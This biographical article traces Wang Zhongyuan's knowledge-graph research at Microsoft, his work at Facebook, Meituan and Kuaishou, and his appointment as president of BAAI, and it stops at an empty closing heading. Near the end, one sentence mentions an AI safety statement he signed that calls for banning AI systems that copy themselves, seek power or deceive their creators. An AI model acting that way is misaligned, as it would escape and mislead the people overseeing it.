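# Wang Zhongyuan: from knowledge-graph research to president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

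## What did Wang Zhongyuan study, and what did he research at Microsoft?

Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远) is a Chinese computer scientist and, since 2024, the president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Before that he worked at Microsoft Research Asia, at Facebook and at the Chinese internet companies Meituan and Kuaishou. He became known for his work on knowledge graphs.

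A knowledge graph is a database of things and the relations between them that software can use to look up and combine facts. Each thing, such as a person, a city or a film, is called an entity. Each fact is stored as a triple of subject, relation and object. From the triples (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) and (Paris, located in, France), a program can work out that the Eiffel Tower is in France, although nobody entered that fact. Much of Wang's work at Microsoft drew on a graph built mainly around one relation, "is a", as in (apple, is a, fruit).

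### Renmin University

Wang entered Renmin University of China, in Beijing, to study international economics and trade, and the university then moved him to computer science. The details of his student years come only from Meituan Technology Team's *Interview with Dr. Wang Zhongyuan*, a profile by the company that employed him in 2019.

As an undergraduate, Wang joined WAMDM, the web and mobile data laboratory of the database researcher Meng Xiaofeng. He worked there on OrientX, a database that stores XML documents (text marked up with nested tags) as trees instead of breaking them up into tables. He also worked on the Deep Web, data that a website shows only in answer to a query, such as a shop's stock list. To combine data from several such sites, one has to recognise which thing each record describes. Wang wrote a paper on this problem, called entity recognition, which China's national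 database conference, NDBC, accepted in 2006. The next year he received an undergraduate scholarship from SIGMOD, the main international conference on databases, which awarded seven worldwide. He continued to work on identifying what a piece of text refers to for the next decade.

His publications in the computer science bibliography dblp start a little later, with a 2009 paper on indexing cloud data that he wrote with Meng and three others. The site lists him as *Zhongyuan Wang 0006* to distinguish him from at least five other researchers who publish under the same name, two of them at Wuhan University.

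After his master's degree, Wang turned down Baidu, Tencent and IBM to wait for Microsoft Research Asia, which, according to Meituan Technology Team, made him the first offer in his cohort. The online directory labindex's *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)* says he ranked first among all the candidates interviewed. Meituan's account is safer, since getting the first offer doesn't mean he ranked first.

He therefore started at Microsoft without a doctorate. labindex places all three of his degrees at Renmin. A directory of this kind is weak evidence, but two papers published five years after he joined Microsoft are consistent with it. *Short Text Understanding Through Lexical-Semantic Analysis* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2015) and *Query Understanding through Knowledge-Based Conceptualization* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) both list him at Renmin as well as at Microsoft, and Meng co-authored the second.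 So Wang most probably took his doctorate at Renmin while working at Microsoft, and was still enrolled or had only just finished in 2015. None of these sources gives the year of the degree.

### Microsoft Research Asia and Probase

Wang joined Microsoft Research Asia, the company's laboratory in Beijing, in 2010 and left for Facebook in 2016, according to MIT Technology Review's *Zhongyuan Wang*, the citation for an award he won in 2018. In Wang's first year there, Bill Gates visited the laboratory and Wang showed him some early knowledge-graph work. Gates liked it, which strengthened Wang's belief in the direction he had chosen. This is Wang's own recollection, which Meituan Technology Team published about nine years later.

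The laboratory's work centred on Probase, a very large knowledge graph of "X is a kind of Y" facts taken from web text, each with a probability. Wu, Li and colleagues (2012) explained in *Probase* how they built it. Their program searched 1.68 billion web pages for six sentence patterns that the computational linguist Marti Hearst had listed twenty years earlier, among them "X such as Y", "X including Y" and "Y and other X". When it found "fruits such as apples", it added one to its count for the pair (apple, is a, fruit).

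Patterns alone easily produce errors. Given "animals other than dogs such as cats", a naive program concludes that a cat is a dog, because "dogs" is nearest to "such as". Earlier systems had mostly tried to improve by finding more patterns. Wu and colleagues kept the six patterns fixed and instead used counts of the pairs already found. On its first pass the program has no counts to use, so it skips the sentence. By the second pass it has found "animals such as cats" many times and "dogs such as cats" hardly ever, so it compares the likelihood of the two readings and keeps "animals" if the ratio is high enough. It repeats the passes until it finds no new pairs. The second pass added the most pairs, because the program could then interpret many sentences it had skipped. Counts also help with names that contain "and". For example, the program can tell that "Procter and Gamble" is one company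 because "Procter" on its own almost never appears in a list of companies.

The program then arranges the pairs into a hierarchy, which is difficult when a word has several senses. "Plants", for example, can mean living things such as trees or industrial sites with steam turbines. The program starts with a small hierarchy for each sentence and merges two under the same word only if the lists below that word overlap enough. "Plants such as trees and grass" merges with "plants such as trees, grass and herbs" but not with "plants such as steam turbines, pumps, and boilers". The program can also place one hierarchy below another when a word in the longer list has its own hierarchy with similar contents.

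Finally the program attaches probabilities. Plausibility measures how likely a pair is to be true at all:

P(x, y) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the confidence that the i-th sentence supporting the pair is right, which depends on factors such as the standing of the web page and the pattern in the sentence. The pair is false only if all its sentences are wrong. If three sentences each have a 50% chance of being right, the probability that the pair is true is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The formula treats the sentences as independent because different people write different pages. But people often copy from other web pages, so the formula probably overstates the certainty of popular claims.

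Typicality measures how good an example something is of a concept. A robin, for instance, is a more typical bird than an ostrich. An instance's typicality is its share of the total evidence for the concept, with each count weighted by plausibility. Most earlier databases of this kind stored only whether something belonged to a category.

Probase contained 2,653,872 concepts and 20,757,545 "is a" pairs. YAGO, a rival built from Wikipedia, had 352,297 concepts, and Freebase, which relied on volunteers, had 1,450. Probase could recognise at least one term in 81% of the 50 million most frequent queries on Microsoft's search engine Bing. To measure precision, Wu and colleagues chose 40 concepts, drew up to 50 entries from each and asked human judges to check them, who found 92.8% correct. The reported precision of comparable systems built from the open web was between 64% and 80%, while YAGO's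 was 95%, from much cleaner text.

The sample had at most 2,000 pairs and favoured concepts with many instances. The median concept tested had 917 instances, whereas the average concept in Probase has about six. Precision could be quite different for obscure concepts, which make up most of Probase. Measured precision also fell with each pass, from 97.3% at the start, because a wrong pair included in the counts makes the program more likely to accept others like it.

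### From words to concepts

Conceptualization means mapping the words of a short text to the concepts they most probably stand for. Search queries and tweets are too short for methods that look for statistical themes across a long document, and this is where a store of outside knowledge helps. In 2011 Song, Wang and colleagues, in *Short Text Conceptualization Using a Probabilistic Knowledgebase*, combined the counts in Probase with Bayes' rule (the Wang in that short form is Haixun Wang, a senior researcher at the laboratory; Wang Zhongyuan was the third author). The rule is:

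P(c|E) ∝ P(c) ∏ P(e|c)

E is the set of terms in the text, e is each term in turn, and c is a candidate concept. P(c) is how common the concept is regardless of the text, and P(e|c) is how typical the term is of that concept. The program multiplies these numbers for each candidate, then scales the results so they add up to one.

An example with invented counts shows how this works. Suppose that the database holds only two concepts and 60,000 pairs.

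| | fruit | company |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Pairs with "apple" | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Pairs with "microsoft" | 1 | 2,500 |

The starting probabilities are 1/6 for fruit and 5/6 for company. P(apple|fruit) is 0.10 and P(apple|company) is 0.03. For "apple" alone, fruit scores 1/6 × 0.10 = 0.0167 and company scores 5/6 × 0.03 = 0.025, so company is the better guess, with a probability of 60%. Apple is more typical as a fruit than as a company, but company still scores higher because companies are much more common in this database.

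P(microsoft|fruit) is 0.0001, because of one stray sentence, and P(microsoft|company) is 0.05. Adding the word "microsoft" therefore lowers the score for fruit to 0.00000167 and the score for company to 0.00125, so company now has 99.9% of the total. Without the stray sentence, the score for fruit would be exactly zero, and no later evidence could raise it. Wu and colleagues had the same problem when extracting pairs, and replaced the zero with a small positive number.

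In the real data, the concepts get narrower as more terms are added. Wu and colleagues reported that "India" alone gives country or region, "India" and "China" together give Asian country or developing country, and adding "Brazil" gives emerging market.

The rule works best when all the terms are examples of the same kind of thing, as these countries are, but in many queries they are not. In "read harry potter" the name stands for a book and in "watch harry potter" for a film, and the only clue is the verb, which is not an instance of anything. Both 2015 papers addressed this weakness. In one, Wang Zhongyuan, the first author, and his colleagues used the verbs, adjectives and attributes around a term as evidence for its concept. The other, written with Wen Hua, dealt with the whole task of interpreting a query and won the prize.

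### The ICDE 2015 paper

Hua and colleagues won the Best Paper Award at ICDE 2015, a leading conference on data engineering. Their program processes a query in three steps.

The program first works out which words in the query belong together. It lists every word and phrase in the query that is in its vocabulary, then links any two that do not share a word, weighting each link by how well the two terms go together. "April in Paris" is a song, so in "april in paris lyrics" the whole phrase goes well with "lyrics". In "vacation april in paris", the month and the city go better with "vacation" as separate terms. The best reading is the set of terms that share no words, cover the whole query and have the highest average link weight. An exact search takes exponential time, so the program builds sets by picking links at random, choosing heavier ones more often, and keeps the best set it finds,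 which in practice took only three attempts.

The weights come from two sources. Two terms fit together if Probase puts them under similar concepts, or if their concepts tend to occur near each other in web text. Hua and colleagues calculated the nearness scores from a separate network built from web sentences, which gives less weight to distant neighbours and to words like "item" that appear near many different words. They also grouped Probase's concepts into 5,000 clusters, because a network of several million concepts and instances would have been too slow to use.

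Next the program labels each term as a verb, adjective, attribute, concept or instance. A version that compares only neighbouring terms wrongly labels "watch" in "watch free movie" as a product, because "free" often goes with products. The final version compares every pair of terms, including "watch" and "movie", and correctly labels "watch" as a verb.

The last step chooses between the senses of an ambiguous name. The program multiplies each sense's usual weight by its weight given the most closely related term in the query. On its own, "eagles" scores higher as an animal (0.24) than as a band (0.13). When the query also contains "hotel california", a song by the Eagles, band scores 0.46 and animal 0.13.

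Hua and colleagues tested their program on 1,478 real search queries. They compared it with the 2011 method and with a 2013 method by Dongwoo Kim, Haixun Wang and Alice Oh, and they compared its individual steps with standard tools.

| Task | Comparison | Hua and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the query into terms | 95.4% (longest phrase first) | 97.9% |
| Type of each term | 93.2% (Stanford Tagger) | 97.4% |
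| Right concept for a term | 69.4% (2011 method), 70.1% (2013 method) | 94.3% |
| All concepts in a query right | 52.5% (2011 method), 52.6% (2013 method) | 89.0% |

Much of the gain came from the researchers' own type detector. When they replaced it with the Stanford Tagger, a standard grammar tool, accuracy on concepts fell from 94.3% to 83.4%, a loss of about eleven points from a lead of nearly twenty-five over the 2011 method. The program took at most a few hundred milliseconds per query, and the time rose in line with the number of words.

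The size of the lead is partly due to the choice of queries. The researchers chose 1,100 of them because they contained one of eleven ambiguous terms, such as "apple", "pink" or "hotel california", and older methods do worst on those. Fifteen colleagues, three to a query, marked the program's answers as right or wrong without first writing down their own, and people tend to find an answer reasonable once they have seen it. Neither point makes the improvement doubtful, but it would probably be smaller on everyday queries.

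### Who deserves the credit?

MIT Technology Review credits Wang with "the invention of an innovative text understanding approach called Conceptualization". According to the citation, this approach was the first to use a probabilistic common-sense knowledge graph with as many concepts as the human mind, and it won the ICDE 2015 award. The citation also credits him with developing the Microsoft Concept Graph, the part of Probase that Microsoft later released to the public. The related papers, however, list other authors as well.

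| Work | Authors in order | Wang Zhongyuan's place |
|---|---|---|
| Short-text conceptualization, IJCAI 2011 | Yangqiu Song, Haixun Wang, Zhongyuan Wang, Hongsong Li, Weizhu Chen | third of five |
| Probase, SIGMOD 2012 | Wentao Wu, Hongsong Li, Haixun Wang, Kenny Zhu | not an author |
| Short-text understanding, ICDE 2015 | Wen Hua, Zhongyuan Wang, Haixun Wang, Kai Zheng, Xiaofang Zhou | second of five |
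| Query conceptualization, IJCAI 2015 | Zhongyuan Wang, Kejun Zhao, Haixun Wang, Xiaofeng Meng, Ji-Rong Wen | first of five |
| Microsoft Concept Graph, *Data Intelligence* 2019 | Lei Ji, Yujing Wang, Botian Shi, Dawei Zhang, Zhongyuan Wang, Jun Yan | fifth of six |

The citation combines two papers and credits both to Wang. Its claim to be first refers to the 2011 paper by Song and colleagues, and its phrase about a graph as rich as "our mental world" closely follows that paper's abstract. Song was the first author, which in computer science usually means the person who did most of the work. The prize went to a different paper four years later, with Hua as first author, which presents a program that outperforms two other methods, including the one from 2011.

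Author order is only rough evidence of who contributed what, and Wang Zhongyuan may well have contributed more than being listed third suggests. Still, if the group's work had a central figure, Haixun Wang is the stronger candidate. He is an author of four of the five papers in the table, and he gave a talk on the project at Simon Fraser University in Canada in July 2012, according to SFU's *Haixun Wang talks about Probase* (2012). dblp lists 30 papers by Wang Zhongyuan from 2011 to 2017, and Haixun Wang is a co-author of half of them.

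Wang Zhongyuan may have contributed to Probase even though he is not listed as an author of the Probase paper. The paper does not describe how the data was cleaned and instead cites other work, including a 2011 paper by Taesung Lee, Wang Zhongyuan, Haixun Wang and Seung-won Hwang. The claim about the Microsoft Concept Graph may also be sounder than it looks from the 2019 author list. By 2015 Haixun Wang had moved to Google while Wang Zhongyuan was still in Beijing, so Wang Zhongyuan could have been running the project by the time Microsoft prepared the release. This is a guess based on the affiliations on the papers, and his position as fifth of six authors does little to support it.

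His clearest contribution is in the later work on search queries. He was first author of five of the 30 papers, all from 2014 to 2016. Besides the one on query conceptualization, they include two on telling the main word in a query from the words that qualify it, and one on the level of category that people naturally use, between the very general and the very specific. By the time he left Microsoft, he was well enough established to teach the subject. He and Haixun Wang gave a tutorial at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in Berlin in August 2016. *Understanding Short Texts* (Wang and Wang, 2016) covered both knowledge graphs and deep-learning methods that represent meaning without explicit concepts.

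## What did he build at Facebook, Meituan and Kuaishou?

### Facebook

Wang joined Facebook as a research scientist in 2016 and worked on entity linking, which means deciding which person, place or thing in a database a phrase in a text refers to. At Microsoft, he had mostly worked on conceptualization, which means telling what kind of thing a word stands for. Given the post "Phoenix was great last night", conceptualization can get as far as "band" or "city". An entity linker has to pick a specific entry, such as the French band Phoenix, the capital of Arizona or the actor Joaquin Phoenix.

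Such a program usually looks up every entry that shares the name and scores each one against the rest of the text. "Last night" fits both a concert and an evening out in Arizona, but a mention of tickets or a hotel could show which is meant. If the program picks the band, the site can show the post to people who search for the band, suggest the band's page to the writer, or show the writer concert ads. According to Meituan Technology Team, Facebook's search, recommendation, advertising and assistant systems all used the service that Wang led.

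MIT Technology Review credits Wang with leading the team that built the service, which it calls the largest of its kind in the world. According to Meituan's interview, he also improved its performance by about 80% within six months. The interview doesn't specify the measure, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Accuracy can rise by 80% only if it starts below 56%. An 80% cut in errors would take a service from 90% correct to 98%, and an 80% gain in speed might not change accuracy at all. The figure comes from Meituan, his next employer, not from Facebook. His publications don't clarify it, since dblp lists no paper of his about the service and none at all for 2018.

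### Meituan

In 2018 Wang returned to China and joined Meituan-Dianping, a company that delivers meals, sells travel and leisure services and runs the restaurant review site Dianping. According to Meituan Technology Team, he turned down Alibaba, Baidu and several internet start-ups because he thought Meituan's large and varied data gave AI the best chance of making a difference.

Sources differ slightly on his title. In January 2019 the company called him head of the NLP Center in its AI Platform (NLP is natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers). MIT Technology Review lists him as head of the Search and NLP Department, and labindex lists him as senior director for search and NLP. He may have taken on search after setting up the NLP Center.

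His main project was Meituan Brain, a knowledge graph of restaurants, dishes, entertainment and travel. DataFunSummit's *Knowledge Graph Application Cases* dates the start of the work to 2018 and credits the NLP Center. The Meituan Technology Team's own account, *Meituan Brain*, also thanks many other teams in the company, so the graph was a large joint effort led by Wang.

### From a review to a search result

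An invented review shows how the graph grew: "Finally tried Lao Chen's. The spicy crayfish is superb, but there's nowhere to park."

First, a neural network reads the sentence in both directions and labels each word, marking "Lao Chen's" as a restaurant and "spicy crayfish" as a dish. A second program decides how the two are related, in this case that the restaurant serves the dish. The engineers trained it partly by distant supervision, which avoids labelling sentences by hand. This method finds sentences that mention both parts of a fact already in the graph and treats them as examples of the relation. Some of these examples are wrong, because a sentence like "Lao Chen's has run out of spicy crayfish" also mentions both the restaurant and the dish.

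The next step is entity linking, which Wang had worked on at Facebook. Reviews are easy to link to a restaurant because customers post them on its own page, but harder to link to a dish because menus and customers use different names for the same food.

Another network judges the customer's opinion. It gives separate scores for taste, hygiene, surroundings, transport and so on, as well as one for the whole review, according to Meituan Technology Team's *Knowledge Graphs and Their Applications in Meituan's AI Platform*, an account of a talk by Wang. Lao Chen's does well on taste and badly on transport, which a single star rating would hide. The review has now produced three triples:

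| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Lao Chen's | serves | spicy crayfish |
| spicy crayfish at Lao Chen's | taste | good |
| Lao Chen's | parking | poor |

The second fact involves a restaurant, a dish and an opinion, but an ordinary triple can link only two things. Meituan's database therefore allows an extra node for "spicy crayfish at Lao Chen's", with its own triples.

Before the triples enter the graph, a program checks them against a set of rules (a dish can't serve a restaurant, for instance) and gives each one a confidence score, as Probase did. It then merges them with data Meituan already has from the merchant and from outside sources, so that two records of the same restaurant become one. Wang told his interviewers that many of these methods were mature in universities but needed new designs at the scale of billions of entities. For example, comparing every pair among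 1.8 billion entities before merging would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ comparisons, or some 51 years at a billion a second. The program therefore has to narrow the search first, such as by comparing only records in the same district.

The graph can also suggest facts that no review contains. One of the methods the engineers listed, TransE, represents every entity and relation as a list of numbers, and adjusts the numbers until, for true triples,

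subject + relation ≈ object

Suppose Lao Chen's is at (1, 2), "serves" is (3, −1) and spicy crayfish is at (4, 1). The first two add up to exactly (4, 1), so the triple looks true. If steamed bass is at (0, 5), it lies 5.7 units from that sum, so the program rates it as unlikely that Lao Chen's serves it. But the method works poorly for relations like this one. A restaurant serves dozens of dishes, and the formula pushes all of them towards the same point even when they have little else in common.

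In an example from Wang's talk, another customer searches for "spicy crayfish". A search engine that only matches words would also return restaurants whose reviewers hated the crayfish. With the graph, it can put restaurants whose reviewers liked it at the top. The graph was only one of the factors that decided the order of results. Meituan Technology Team's *Evolution of Meituan-Dianping Search Core Ranking* describes how the search engineers replaced older statistical models with a neural network that also used the graph. They trained it directly on NDCG, a standard score for ranked lists that gives more credit for good results near the top. A good restaurant gets full credit in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third, and the total is divided by the highest total that any order could reach.

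Some of Wang's papers from these years deal with the same problems. dblp lists one on judging opinions about separate aspects of a thing (2019), one on using knowledge graphs for recommendation, written with Jure Leskovec of Stanford (2019), and one on generating short tips to go with search results (2020). He was not the first author of these or any other paper after 2016. His name usually comes last or nearly last, where computer scientists tend to put the head of a group.

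### Advice to merchants, and fraud

Meituan also sold restaurants cash-register software that included summaries of customer feedback drawn from the graph. The owner of Lao Chen's might learn that customers love the food but complain about parking, and then make an arrangement with a nearby car park.

For fraud, the engineers used the links between accounts. Community detection looks for groups of accounts with many links to one another and few to anyone else. Label propagation starts from accounts already known to be good or bad and spreads that knowledge along the links. Suppose that four accounts form a chain, each sharing a phone number with the next. The first belongs to a known fraudster and scores 1, the last belongs to a known honest customer and scores 0, and nothing is known about the two in between. The program sets each unknown score to the average of its neighbours:

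c = (1 + d) / 2 and d = (c + 0) / 2

The solution is c = 2/3 and d = 1/3, so the account next to the fraudster gets the higher risk score. This is guilt by association, and a family that shares a phone can look much like a fraud ring, so a high score is only a reason to investigate.

MIT Technology Review reported that Meituan Brain significantly improved search and recommendation and helped the finance teams find fraud rings. Neither the magazine nor Meituan's engineers gave figures for either claim.

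### How big was Meituan Brain?

In his talk, Wang mentioned billions of reviews, tens of thousands of merchant tags and more than 140 million dishes. According to the English summary of his 2019 interview, the graph had 23 concepts, 1.8 billion entities and 600 billion triples. The 23 concepts are probably broad classes such as "restaurant" and "dish", since Probase had over two million concepts in the ordinary sense.

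The summary's figure of 600 billion triples is doubtful, and 60 billion is a better guess. Chinese counts large numbers in units of 亿, a hundred million, so 600亿 is 60 billion, and translators often get this conversion wrong by a factor of ten. With 600 billion triples, the average entity would have 333 facts. An average of 33, from 60 billion triples, seems much more reasonable for a graph full of dishes and small shops. The engineers' technical article mentions only "billions of entities and triples", an odd way to describe 600 billion. A conversion mistake is likely but not certain, since the summary does give a believable figure for the number of entities.

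MIT Technology Review called Meituan Brain the world's largest food and entertainment knowledge graph. The magazine did not compare it with any other graph, but the claim may well be true, since few companies had both the data and a reason to build one.

### The award and his view of knowledge graphs

The magazine made that claim when it named Wang one of its Innovators Under 35 for China, in the "Visionary" category. It announced the 2018 list on 21 January 2019.

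Wang told the magazine that the best way "at present" to make machines understand things was to build a graph of common sense and encyclopedic knowledge and put an inference system on top of it. In his talk at Meituan, he said that deep learning did very well on single tasks but needed enormous amounts of data and computing power, and that people could not see why it gave a particular answer. By contrast, he said, knowledge in a graph could serve many tasks, and people could read it.

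This was a fair criticism of the neural networks of 2018, but it also applied to Meituan Brain, which depended on such networks at almost every step. A person can read the triple (Lao Chen's, parking, poor), but can't easily find out why the network extracted it from the review. The network also still needed plenty of labelled data. Large language models have since done much of what Wang wanted from the graph, and they learned it from text without anyone writing down the triples.

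### Kuaishou

Wang next joined Kuaishou, one of China's largest short-video platforms, where his role is poorly documented. labindex lists him as vice president of technology from 2020 to 2024, in charge of five departments, but the page is undated and gives no source. Two better sources support parts of this. In 贝壳财经's *AI浪潮录｜王仲远* (2026), an interview for the finance desk of the newspaper *Beijing News*, the reporter wrote that Wang was a vice president at a large internet company in 2023 and left in 2024, but did not name the company. A paper from November 2022 lists a Kuaishou email address for him. Only labindex gives the number of departments.

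His publications changed subject around the time he moved to Kuaishou. Until 2020 they were mostly about search, recommendation and text. For 2021, dblp lists papers on finding videos from a written description, detecting deepfakes and converting one person's voice into another's. This range suggests he was managing several teams rather than researching a single project.

*Kuaipedia* (Pan, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) shows how Wang got from text to video. It describes an encyclopedia made of short videos. Wang was the seventh of eight authors, who also included Yangqiu Song, first author of the 2011 paper on conceptualization. The paper starts from the fact that some knowledge is hard to convey in writing. An article can describe a Shiba Inu, but an owner may want to see how to stop the dog from guarding its food. The encyclopedia therefore divides each item (Shiba Inu) into aspects (temperament,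 price, guarding food) and attaches videos to each aspect.

Pan and colleagues took the aspects from Kuaishou searches, keeping up to a hundred for each item. To match a video to an item and an aspect, their program collects the video's caption, cover image, on-screen text and speech transcript. It finds the items mentioned in them, which is ordinary entity linking. Then, for each aspect of each item, it prompts a language model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the video is about the Shiba Inu's hair. It keeps the pair with the highest score if that score is above a fixed threshold.

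The researchers tested this step on about 10,000 labelled examples. Precision is the share of the program's links that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct links that the program finds.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, without training examples | 41.8% | 95.7% |
| BERT-base, trained | 81.5% | 62.7% |
| Pan and colleagues | 83.0% | 65.7% |

GPT-3.5 found nearly all the right links because it accepted far too many. The researchers built their own program on BERT-base, an older and much smaller language model, and their way of asking the question added only 1.5 points of precision and three of recall to BERT-base's results. Most of the gain over GPT-3.5 probably came from training on roughly 33,000 examples.

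Kuaipedia had more than 25 million items and 70 million pairs of item and aspect, but only about one million of those pairs had a video. Those pairs shared 100 million videos, an average of about a hundred each, so popular subjects had far more videos than necessary.

Pan and colleagues also tried the encyclopedia with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in the month they first posted the paper. They asked it ten times whether all bees can sting, and by their count it was wrong every time. It was right once when they added a short description of bees to the question, twice when they added a list of aspects, and all ten times when they added text from the frames of a video about bee stings. They tested only one question, and their marking is questionable, because the answers they accepted in the last round state that only worker bees can sting. Queens can too, as one of ChatGPT's earlier answers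 correctly noted. Still, the experiment gave the knowledge graph a smaller role than Wang had proposed in 2018, since it supplied facts to the language model, which did the reasoning.

By 2023 Wang was co-authoring papers on language models, including the technical report on KwaiYiiMath, a Kuaishou model for mathematics, which lists him nineteenth of 21 authors. The report also lists Fuzheng Zhang, who co-wrote ten of Wang's eleven conference papers from 2019 and 2020. At least one of Wang's close colleagues from Meituan therefore seems to have moved to Kuaishou too.

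## How and when did he become president of BAAI?

Wang became president of BAAI in 2024, most likely by the middle of March, after about eight years at internet companies.

### What is BAAI?

BAAI opened on 14 November 2018 at a technology convention in Beijing, with China's science minister and the city's mayor present, according to Deng's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018). The city's science and technology commission launched it with Haidian, the district where many of Beijing's best universities are, as Beijing Daily reported three years later. Its founding members include AI companies, universities and research institutes.

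BAAI was Beijing's third "new research and development institution", after one for brain science and one for quantum information. These are publicly backed bodies with more freedom over hiring and spending than ordinary state institutes. Huang Tiejun, the Peking University computer scientist who was BAAI's first president, said in June 2026 that the city had given it a free hand and ten years of stable support. His remarks appear in 董's *对话智源王仲远* (2026), an article based on a press briefing by Wang. If the ten years began when BAAI opened, they end in 2028.

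BAAI's stated aim is to do what universities can't do and companies don't want to do. Huang explained this in a newspaper interview, summarised in *Huang Tiejun* (2025), from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab. He said that science needs flashes of genius, whereas technology depends more on material resources and repeated trial and error. University laboratories can rarely afford years of trial and error with thousands of processors, and companies, which can afford it, have little reason to pay for it when nobody knows whether a product will result.

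The president runs the institute, and the chairman heads the council above him. English sources translate the president's title, 院长, as "president", "director" or "dean", so readers can mistake one job for three. At BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, Huang presided over the opening as chairman and Wang reported on the year's research as president. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the council interferes in the research.

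### Wu Dao and the people behind it

In 2020, BAAI brought together about a hundred people for Wu Dao (悟道, roughly "awakening to the Way"), a project to build large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. Wu Dao 2.0, announced in mid-2021, had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns), ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. Parameter count is a poor measure of quality, but the project gave a group of Chinese researchers experience with very large models more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

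Three of them are now well known for their companies: Tang Jie for Zhipu, Yang Zhilin for Moonshot AI, which makes the chatbot Kimi, and Liu Zhiyuan for ModelBest. A fourth BAAI researcher, Wang He, founded the robot company Galbot. Because of these companies, 贝壳财经 has called BAAI the Whampoa of Chinese AI, after the military academy that trained many of China's commanders in the 1920s.

The usual story that these people built Wu Dao and then left to start companies is too simple, partly because many BAAI researchers had never worked there full time. Around 2021, 94 of its roughly 260 researchers and engineers were part-time "BAAI scholars", according to Beijing Daily. Zhipu had also existed since 2019, before the Wu Dao project began. The website of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists Tang as Zhipu's chief scientist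 and a professor at Tsinghua University, and Zhang Peng as its founder and chief executive. 贝壳财经 reports that BAAI "incubated" all these companies, which is probably too strong a word for Zhipu. 邱's *专访智源研究院院长王仲远* (2026) says more cautiously that the main founders of the four companies had all done related research at BAAI.

Wang can take little credit for any of this, because by June 2024, a few months after he arrived, executives from Zhipu and ModelBest were already attending BAAI's conference and Galbot was one of its partners. He also inherited two projects from 2023, BGE and FlagOpen. BGE is a family of models that turn text into lists of numbers, so that a program can find passages with similar meanings. Wang had worked on a similar problem at Microsoft, matching queries to text. FlagOpen is a free set of tools for building large models on chips from different manufacturers.

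### The date of the appointment

Wang was president by the middle of June 2024. The best evidence is a news report from the time, Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024), which names him as president and Huang as chairman.

Wang was probably president by March 2024. BAAI co-hosted one of the AI safety dialogues in Beijing on 10 and 11 March. The organisers' press release of 17 March, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), names Huang as the current chairman. It doesn't mention Wang, but if Huang had moved up, BAAI needed a new president. Wang also signed the statement from the meeting. The organisers' website lists him among the signatories as BAAI's director, but this doesn't prove that he had the title when he signed, because the organisers have updated the list since then. It describes Geoffrey Hinton as a Nobel Prize winner, and Hinton won the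 prize in October 2024.

The more exact date of February 2024 comes from labindex, which cites no source. It fits the other evidence, but nothing confirms it. In an interview that 贝壳财经 published in November 2026, the reporter asked Wang why he had joined BAAI at the beginning of 2024, and he answered without correcting the date.

Some accounts give 2023, but the reporter dates both his departure from Kuaishou and his appointment to 2024. None of these sources is a BAAI announcement, so 2024 is the safest date to give, and February 2024 is plausible.

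### The succession

Wang replaced Huang, who had replaced Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman. Zhang had been assistant managing director of Microsoft Research Asia, where Wang later worked, and then chief executive of the software company Kingsoft.

| | Chairman | President |
|---|---|---|
| From November 2018 | Zhang Hongjiang | Huang Tiejun |
| From early 2024 at the latest | Huang Tiejun | Wang Zhongyuan |

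The two changes may not have happened at the same time. SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker's profile dated 4 December 2023, is headed "Chairman, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence", but its biography calls Zhang chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee, a different post. He still held the committee post in March 2024, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). Either Zhang held both posts in December, or he had already left the council and the heading was loosely worded. If he had left, Huang could have been both chairman and president for a few months.

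The change also moved the presidency from a professor to a former company vice president, and the chairmanship from a former chief executive to a professor. Both men were still in their posts in June 2026, according to 沈's *第八届北京智源大会召开* (2026).

Several directories are out of date or contradict themselves:

- The BAAI page on labindex lists Zhang as "Founder & Chairman" and Huang as "Board Chairman". Only Huang is chairman now.
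- The Wire China's *China's AI Industry* has "Dean" at the top of Huang's entry, although the text below correctly describes him as the former president.
- Huang's profile on his own laboratory's website, *Tiejun Huang*, from Peking University's Brain-inspired Lab, still has him as both dean and president of BAAI, which are the same job and now Wang's.

### Why did he leave Kuaishou?

Wang told 贝壳财经 that the main reason was the shock of ChatGPT. He had followed OpenAI's models since the start of the GPT series, but GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT affected him far more than the earlier ones. He had thought a machine with general intelligence was forty or fifty years away, and now thought it might take four or five.

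In 2023, soon after the release of GPT-4, Wang taught a lesson on AI to a class of eight- and nine-year-olds. He showed them how it could write their essays and solve their maths problems. A girl asked what was left for them to learn if AI could do everything, and what they would do in the future. Wang said the question went straight to his heart and that he was still thinking about many such questions.

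He came to believe that large models could start an industrial revolution lasting decades, and he asked himself what part he should play in it. Since the technology was at an early stage, he thought it mattered most to advance it further and to make sure that people used AI for good. A non-profit research institute seemed to him a place to do both.

He gave this account more than two and a half years after the move, when he was head of an institute that presents itself as working for the public good. People tend to remember their decisions as tidier than they were, and a schoolgirl's question is a more appealing reason to give than a job offer. He did not say who approached him or whether he was already thinking of leaving Kuaishou.

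Still, the part about ChatGPT is plausible, since ChatGPT could do much of what he had spent years building knowledge graphs for, without using one. There is also some evidence from the time that he was concerned about how people use AI. The statement he signed in March 2024 called for a ban on developing systems that can copy themselves, seek power or deceive their creators. But BAAI had helped to organise the meeting, and its president would probably have signed anyway.

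### The BAAI model

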